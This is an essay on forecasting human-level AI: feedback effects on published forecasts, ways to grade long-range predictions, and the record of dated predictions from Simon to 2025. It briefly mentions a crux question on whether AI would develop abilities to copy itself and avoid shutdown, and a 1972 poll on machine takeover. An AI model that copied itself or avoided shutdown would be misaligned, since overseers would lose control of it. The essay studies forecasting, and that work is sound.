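Suppose HLMI has a 95% chance by 2075 if nobody publishes a forecast, and that every ten points in a published forecast frighten governments into measures that lower the chance by five points. If a forecaster publishes 95%, the chance falls to 47.5%, so publishing the forecast makes it wrong. If she publishes 47.5%, governments do less and the chance is about 71%. She can be right only by publishing about 63%, because 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.63 is about 0.63. Herbert Simon proved in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*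 (1954) that election forecasters can in principle always find such a figure, provided that voters' reactions don't jump suddenly as the published number changes. But to find it, a forecaster has to know how people will react, and nobody knows that even roughly for AI.

Feedback also makes it hard to grade people who raise an alarm, because a warning that helps prevent a disaster looks like a false alarm. In 1997, some of the people Tetlock questioned thought nuclear deterrence was fragile and gave nuclear war higher probabilities than their colleagues did. By 2022, they had the worse scores. They may have been wrong about deterrence, but Tetlock and colleagues note that the accuracy of people with this view also depends on whether states respond to danger by building weapons or by trying to stop their spread.

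The same problem affects early warning signs. In a small study of AI risk, experts thought human extinction would be more than twice as likely if AI systems had earlier shut large numbers of people out of bank accounts, elections or jobs. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why, since such a shock might get politicians to act. The institute replied that in another of its studies, participants who were worried about AI did expect the danger to fall if there were escalating disasters that killed people or caused great damage, mostly because these might get politicians to act.

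### Questions that resolve by 2030

A reader who doesn't want to wait until 2075 can look for an event in the next few years about which Chloe and Karl disagree. Suppose Chloe gives an 80% chance that some firm will let AI run its entire accounts department by 2030, and Karl gives 30%. A reader who trusts them equally starts with a 55% chance of HLMI by 2075, halfway between Chloe's forecast of 90% and Karl's of 20%. Under Bayes' rule, that chance rises to 71% if a firm does this by 2030 and falls to 36% if none does.

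The usual measure of how useful such a question is, value of information, compares the reader's uncertainty before and after the answer. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define it as H(p) minus the average of H after the answer, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

is highest at 50% and zero at certainty. The accounts question removes about 9% of the reader's uncertainty, which is useful but far from decisive, even though Chloe and Karl disagree sharply about it.

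Disagreements about AI have proved hard to resolve in practice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of work in 2023 by eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who weren't. By the end, the median worried participant gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

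The sceptics and the worried group disagreed about the risk of catastrophe, but hardly at all about whether advanced AI would arrive. The sceptics' median forecast was a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the worried group's was 88%. The arrival of such AI would therefore not show which group had been right about the danger.

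Choosing better questions helps. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 24 experts and forecasters and turned their suggestions into 75 questions about AI risk. Eight skilled forecasters then judged how much the answers would change their views on extinction. The new questions that resolve in 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. One of those popular questions, about a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor on the Turing test, was worth 0.27% of what a perfect answer would be worth. With eight judges, the exact ratio of nine means little, but it's plausible that people prefer questions that are fun to forecast. AI isn't much help in finding good questions yet, at least in the test by Dai and colleagues, where the strongest of eight language models only narrowly beat a baseline that picked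 moments at random.

So far, forecasters' records on near-term questions have not helped us decide whom to trust about distant ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checked 38 questions from 2022 that had come due and found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on risks by 2100.

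The next batch, due in 2030, includes whether Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Domain experts put the probability at 9%, and forecasters with strong records put it at 1%. If he does, the result would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he does not, as both groups expected, it would favour the forecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

### Revisions

Chloe could publish a new figure every January, which would give her critics 49 revisions to examine before 2075. If her probabilities are sound, her current figure must equal the average of the figures she might hold after the next piece of news, weighted by how likely each one is. In the accounts example, the reader expected a yes with 55% probability, and 0.55 × 71% + 0.45 × 36% comes to about 55%, the figure she started with. A forecaster who expects her figure to rise on average should already have raised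 it.

A good forecaster's expected revision has to average zero, but its direction can still be predictable, so the common rule that it can't be goes slightly too far. Chloe's 2075 figure was 89% at the end of 2022. By her curve, there was a 90% chance that HLMI wouldn't arrive in the next four years, which would lower the figure by about one point, and a 10% chance that it would arrive, which would raise the figure by eleven points. The figure would probably fall, even though the average change, weighted by those chances, was zero.

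The rule also applies only to the probability of a fixed event, not to a date such as the 50% year. Looking at a chart of past forecasts, Muehlhauser estimated by eye that the median date for human-level AI had moved back about one year for every year that passed. This need not mean the forecasters made a mistake. A forecaster who gives HLMI a 2% chance of arriving each year will always have a 50% year about 34 years away, but her probability of HLMI by 2075 would fall from 72% at the end of 2012 to 63% by the end of 2026. Muehlhauser suspected a less flattering explanation, that people with no idea when a technology will come tend to say ten to fifty years.

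A critic can also test the size of the revisions. If the average change is always zero, the expected sum of all the squared revisions, from today until the answer is known, is p(1 − p). For Chloe that is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A single swing from 90% to 60% would already reach that total, since 0.3² is also 0.09. If she swings back and forth like that every few years, she is probably overreacting to the news, and a critic could say so by 2035. Passing this test doesn't make a forecaster right, though, since Karl could repeat 20% every January until the 2070s without raising suspicion about the size of his revisions.

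Another way to avoid the wait is to grade forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgments. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes this method, called reciprocal scoring, for top forecasters. They get their grades within weeks and have a reason to take the question seriously. But if they all share a mistake, each will score well for predicting it.

### What longer-range forecasts have shown

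The best evidence on long-range forecasts comes from a study by Tetlock and colleagues, who questioned 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 and graded their answers in 2022. Both groups estimated the chance that each country on a list would openly declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for border changes.

The forecasts about nuclear weapons were good. Specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, and non-specialists 0.057. The specialists' score worsened from about 0.02 at five years to about 0.05 at 25, but that was still better than the score of about 0.10 for someone who knew in advance that 12% of the 25-year cases would come true and forecast 12% for each. Specialists did no better than non-specialists on borders, where errors grew two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons.

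Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they made forecasting easier by picking events that change slowly and have known causes. Participants spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared nuclear weapons, so the specialists' success depends on their having been worried about those three countries.

The HLMI question is more like another question from 1997, on nuclear war, because neither event had a relevant precedent to count. Both sides in the Cold War had nuclear weapons, but neither used them. The specialists gave nuclear war within 25 years an 11% chance and the others gave it 18%. No war occurred, so the specialists scored better. Their better score depended on that one outcome, since a war before 2007 would have given them a worse score than the others, 0.85 against 0.73.

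The survey's respondents were looking more than sixty years ahead, further than any forecast in the study by Tetlock and colleagues that can be graded so far. Tetlock and colleagues projected that forecasters would do no better on borders than answering 50% to every question once they looked about fifty years ahead, while nuclear specialists would still do better than that at a hundred years. These projections extrapolate from 25 years of data to periods up to four times as long, and they don't show which of the two topics HLMI resembles.

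Older forecasts are little help. Muehlhauser looked for collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that most were too vague to grade or had no probability attached. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. As far as he could tell, even the people behind the most prominent studies never checked how their forecasts turned out.

### The 2075 headline as a checkable forecast

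A version of Big Think's headline that could be graded might read "Machines 90% likely to match workers in 95% of jobs by 2075, says forecaster", with these terms underneath:

1. Machines must do at least 95% of the occupations on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' list, as it stands in 2026, at least as well as the median person paid to do each one. They may have six months of training per job and may cost up to 10,000 times as much as the worker.
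2. The deadline is 31 December 2075, and a panel of labour economists, chosen by a method fixed in advance, decides by majority vote.
3. The forecaster is Chloe, who gives the event a 90% chance by the deadline and a 50% chance by the end of 2048.
4. The forecast counts even if governments or companies slow AI down. Without a lasting slowdown her figure is 95%, and with one it is 70%. The forecast is void only if a war or disaster kills more than a tenth of humanity.
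5. She publishes a new figure every January with her reasons, and an answer to the question about accounts departments in 2030.

Muehlhauser suggested the limits in the first term in 2015 to make Müller and Bostrom's definition more exact. This forecast can't be attributed to the survey's respondents without asking them again, because they answered a question about "most human professions", which may be a much lower bar than 95% of a list.

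The terms still need to name an institution to keep the record and convene the panel, since Chloe may not live to 2075. A national statistics office would be a sensible choice because it already counts jobs.

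## How have earlier dated predictions fared?

Nobody can check a forecast for 2075 yet, but researchers have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Nearly all of those dates were too early. Forecasts of narrower achievements have a more mixed record, and in the early 2020s AI reached several milestones years before experts expected.

### Simon, Minsky and Vinge

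In a 1957 talk written with his colleague Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He predicted that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage.

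A "visible future" has no deadline, so nobody can show that the claim was wrong. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes two predictions from the same talk that did have one: within ten years, a computer would be world chess champion, and a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The chess prediction came true thirty years late, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

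In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". No such machines existed in 1980. Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate Simon's claim, because Simon also expected humans to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as driving earth-moving equipment. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better. If a machine does bookkeeping ten times as fast as a person and digs twice as fast, it makes sense to put the machine on the books and leave the digging to people. Simon expected people to keep some jobs, but he still predicted machines that could do all of them.

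Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, supposedly made the most notorious prediction. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quoted him as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight, and it would reach genius level a few months after it began to educate itself.

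The deadline passed in 1978 without any such machine, but Minsky may never have made the prediction. He wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in a 1997 book he called the quotation "made up". He recalled thinking that an intelligent system could take anywhere from four to four hundred years, though the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him saying so dates from 1981. Darrach was careless. He misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that with the right equipment the robot could roam the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. One of the robot's builders said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context.

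Minsky did publish a similar prediction under his own name. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is thirty years, that prediction had failed by 1997, though his record looks much less foolish without the *Life* quotation.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, claimed in a 1993 essay that "within thirty years" people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that the human era would end soon afterwards. In 2023 the best AI systems were not superhuman in general, so on an ordinary reading his prediction was wrong. But "technological means" is a loose phrase. If a company builds a superintelligence in 2028 with chips and methods that existed in 2023, Vinge's defenders could argue that the means existed by his deadline. He also wrote in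 the same essay that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not yet passed.

| Forecaster | Year made | Event | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Thirty years late |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Failed |
| Good | 1962 | Machines cause an explosion in science | 1978 | Failed |
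| Minsky | 1967 | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | About 1997 | Failed |
| Minsky (disputed) | 1970 | A machine as intelligent as an average person | 1978 | Failed |
| Vinge | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Probably failed |
| Legg | 2008 | AI passes the human level | Mid-2020s | Depends on the definition |

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, moved his date back sixteen years between 1962 and 1970. He first guessed 1978, then expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years. The last prediction in the table is by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) cites it as an example of optimism among experts. Legg's prediction has held up better than the others, since some researchers now say that AGI exists, though AI still falls short of most strict definitions.

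### A poll from 1972

Most computer scientists of the period were more cautious than Simon. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. They estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level". According to Muehlhauser, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. (AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* puts almost all of them above twenty years, but three-quarters is closer.)

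Most of these people were probably too early as well. Those who said 20 years or less were wrong by 1992, and those who said 20 to 50 years were wrong by 2022, at least by any definition that involves doing most people's jobs. Together they make up nearly six in ten respondents, and only the most cautious group can still be right. The poll is a crude record, though, because respondents don't seem to have had any option between 20 and 50 years and gave no probabilities.

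The respondents also rated the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called it "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". They didn't have to give a year or define a takeover, so their answers can't be checked. But the answers show that a good part of the field took the idea seriously more than fifty years ago. Most respondents also thought that machine intelligence would enhance human culture rather than let it wither.

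Michie was modest about all this. He wrote that forecasting lacked an objective basis and that he could only record "samples of subjective opinion".

### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to replace anecdotes like these with data. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with advanced AI, had searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the 50% year if the forecaster gave a year with 50% probability. Some predictions were for machines slightly below human level or far above it, and he left their dates unchanged because the two kinds were about equally common.

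The dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between two predictions were common. The most popular range was 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, with 34 of the 95 predictions (36%). A cynical explanation is that someone who says "twenty years" is working on a technology that will matter soon, but will probably have retired before anyone can prove them wrong.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Of 62 expert predictions, 34% put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39% of 33 predictions by other people. If the finding were right, experience building AI would not help a researcher predict when human-level AI will arrive.

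Four years later, Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the comparison rested on a mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their public spreadsheet had a column for how each forecaster had reached the date, with "expert authority" as one possible entry, but no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. Exactly 62 predictions had the "expert authority" label, the same as the supposed number of experts. But the label meant that a prediction relied on expert intuition without further argument, so an AI researcher who explained her reasoning would be counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who repeated a researcher's hunch would be counted as an expert. Darrach, who wrote the Life article, was counted as an expert.

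Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, appeared in both groups because the data contained several predictions by each of them. This overlap made the two groups unlikely to differ much.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by the forecaster's occupation:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
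| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, with people trying to build general intelligence twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose 10 to 25 years. This fits the 2012–13 survey, where the AGI conference-goers gave the earliest 50% year. Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse", so the table is weak evidence that expertise matters, though still better than the comparison it replaced.

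The forecasts still disagree widely after the correction, because the disagreement doesn't depend on who counts as an expert. They also still cluster around twenty years away, except among people who are neither AI researchers nor futurists. Mainstream AI researchers, whose opinion matters most here, chose that range only half as often as AGI researchers did. The cluster isn't necessarily a sign of bias. People who have no idea of the date might sensibly spread their guesses around a few decades and favor round numbers such as twenty.

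### Predicting a breakthrough just before one's death

The Maes–Garreau law is a more personal explanation for early dates. It is the claim that people expect a great technology to arrive just before they die, in time to save them. Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine Wired, proposed it in 2007 and named it after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had collected public predictions of when people would copy their minds into computers and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. The years reportedly matched, but according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept the data.

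In its edited version of the 95 predictions, AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' ages and how many years away they expected human-level AI to be. Age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in those waiting times. If everyone had expected to live to 80 and predicted human-level AI for the year they turned 80, a 30-year-old would have said 50 years, a 70-year-old would have said 10, and the correlation would have been −1, the strongest negative value possible.

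Armstrong and Sotala also checked the law by estimating how long the forecaster could expect to live for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. That is not much more than the one in six or so that would have done so by chance if the dates had been scattered evenly over sixty years.

These tests don't rule out a weaker version of the law, that many people predict human-level AI within their own lifetimes. Kelly's own small search for singularity predictions supports only that version. The full law might also hold for technologies that, unlike human-level AI, are meant to save people from death directly, such as copying minds.

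### Bold dates get published

Unless one accepts a very easy definition, human-level AI hasn't arrived, so every forecast of it whose deadline has passed was wrong. All expired forecasts would also be wrong on the day before human-level AI arrived, so their failure doesn't show whether forecasts of 2050 or 2100 are too early or too late.

Armstrong and Sotala missed a version of this problem when they compared 15 failed predictions with the whole collection. Because the two sets had similar waiting times, Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer predictions suffered from the same errors as the old ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why that doesn't follow from the similarity.

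Even if forecasters' habits never change, the forecasts that have already failed can have shorter waits than forecasts as a whole. For example, if one forecaster predicts a wait of 10 years, another 20 and another 30 in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, six of the nine forecasts will have failed by the end of 2010. These are all three from 1980, the two shorter ones from 1990 and the shortest from 2000. Their average wait is about 17 years, compared with 20 for all nine. So if the failed forecasts have the same pattern of waits as the whole collection, forecasters' habits have probably changed.

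Early public statements seem to have been unusually bold. All six statements in the dataset from before 1980 gave waiting times below the collection's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would do so is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. By contrast, the middle answer in the 1972 poll was 50 years. The people who published dates were evidently more hopeful than the field as a whole, probably because a researcher who expects nothing dramatic has little reason to write about it. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications didn't indicate how soon human-level AI would come.

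The people who compile such collections also bias them. Muehlhauser sorted 65 of the predictions and found that 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews. He suspects that researchers from another social circle would have found quite different forecasts.

A forecaster's reputation can depend on which quotation is chosen. Mitchell includes Claude Shannon, the father of information theory, among the overconfident pioneers because in 1961 he expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. Muehlhauser makes Shannon his main example of a sensible sceptic, quoting a 1963 passage in which Shannon wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". Both quotations appear to be genuine, and either one alone would give a reader the wrong idea of Shannon's views.

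*Accuracy of AI Predictions* (AI Impacts, 2015) gives rough estimates of two biases in these forecasts. AI Impacts guessed that predictions people volunteer are less than a decade more optimistic than survey answers, and that asking people who were drawn to the field by their optimism makes forecasts about two decades earlier. These are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that the choice of people affects forecasts more than publicity does.

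Muehlhauser's history also weakens the common claim that AI researchers have always promised human-level AI and failed, because most of the embarrassing dates come from one short period. Mitchell describes repeated cycles of overconfidence, with a second wave in the 1980s. Muehlhauser agrees about the second wave but thinks it was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. The collection has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, and two of them are by the same person.

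### When the experts were too late

In mid-2021 Mitchell listed conversational companions among the technologies that had turned out much harder to build than people expected. OpenAI released ChatGPT about eighteen months later. She hadn't given a date, but the AI researchers who had given dates for similar abilities were just as surprised.

At first the researchers' record looked excellent. In his June 2023 article *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 specific milestones, such as writing a high school history essay and winning at poker, by comparing each milestone's median 50% year with what had happened. By his count, AI had reached six milestones earlier than forecast and six later, which is about what one would hope for from a 50% year. The researchers had given 2023 for the essay, which was exactly right in his judgement. Only one result fell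 outside the range they had been 90% sure of. They had been almost certain that AI would beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by 2023, and it still hadn't.

Then Alexander looked at the 2022 survey, which had the same questions. This time AI had reached nine milestones earlier than forecast and none later. For eight of the nine, the researchers had put the chance of such an early date below 10%.

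Three of the nine milestones had already happened when the researchers answered. AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and decided that they must have misunderstood the question. That explanation doesn't apply to the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

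The count of nine early milestones and none late overstates the case a little, because every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so no milestone could have been late by June 2023. The eight big surprises are better evidence. If the researchers' 10% years had been sound, at most about three of the 32 milestones should have come that early. But the eight aren't independent, because a single product accounts for five of the nine early arrivals. Alexander's grades also involved judgement, and they stop in 2023.

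The researchers were also poor at guessing the order in which AI would reach the milestones. The correlation between the predicted and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2. They again expected the Angry Birds milestone soonest.

The biggest miss may be in mathematics. In 2016 the median forecast for when machines would prove new theorems worthy of a top journal was 2066. If OpenAI's recent claims to have solved open problems hold up, and the proofs meet that standard, the forecast was about forty years too late.

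The Forecasting Research Institute similarly said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to expect the panel's nearer-term forecasts to prove too late. It is weaker evidence that the panel's 2050 date for AGI is too late, because a model can do very well on a benchmark and still be unable to do a job.

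People with practice in forecasting do somewhat better. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI, that compared the site's forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession. The rule estimates the chance of an event only from how often it has happened so far. After k successes in n attempts, it gives (k + 1)/(n + 2). Metaculus beat the rule on AI questions, but by only about 70% of its margin on all questions. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or the site's AI questions may just have been harder.

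### When the forecasters were too early

Short-range predictions by individuals, by contrast, have mostly been too bold. *2025 in AI predictions* grades twelve predictions about 2025 made between 2023 and 2025. Nine were too bold, one was partly right and one was correct. The correct one was Gary Marcus's prediction that no single system would manage more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of the year.

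Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The reviewer judged this false in any sense that mattered. Another forecaster expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, but the best score was 37.2%. Someone else thought an AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement.

The only clear underestimate was Jessica Taylor's. In 2023 she thought models might learn to solve a particular word puzzle by 2025 but would still fail at similar puzzles that people find easy. She later wrote that she had underestimated the progress of language models, especially those that reason before they answer.

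The reviewer warns that people who expect AI to be impressive soon are more likely to make notable predictions. Twelve predictions from a convenience sample can't show that forecasters in general were too optimistic about 2025. But the AI Futures Project, in a more systematic grading, also found slower progress than predicted, with 2025 at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

### How both can be true

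The forecasts differ partly because different people made them. The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to hundreds of researchers, most of whom would never have announced a date without being asked. The predictions about 2025 came from people who wanted to say something about the near future. The field was similarly divided in 1972, with a cautious majority and a bold minority.

The milestones that arrived early were mostly text tasks, such as answering open-ended questions. Many of the failed predictions, from Simon's "any work" to half of all white-collar jobs, were about replacing people, which requires reliability and often the ability to see and handle objects. Mitchell quotes Minsky's explanation that "easy things are hard", meaning that machines struggle most with what people do without thinking, such as walking down a crowded pavement. In 2016 researchers expected AI to fold laundry as well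 as the best humans by about 2021, but it still couldn't two years after that date. The overestimate for Humanity's Last Exam is an exception to this pattern, since that is a written test.

Forecasters may also give much the same waiting time whatever year it is. Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 surveys and found that the predicted date for the median milestone had moved three years later. It would not have moved if the researchers had kept to their dates, and it would have moved six years if they had repeated the same waiting time. He suspects that people pick a number that sounds right for a hard but possible problem. In 2016 the researchers predicted a wait of about seven years for the history essay, which happened to be correct. In 2022 they still predicted three years, although the task was only months away.

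This habit alone can produce both errors. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2045, and that every year from 1957 onwards somebody says it is twenty years away. Forecasts made before 2025 will be too early, the one from 1965 by sixty years, and those made after 2025 will be too late, the one from 2040 by fifteen. Until 2045, though, anyone who checks the forecasts whose dates have passed will find only ones that were too early.
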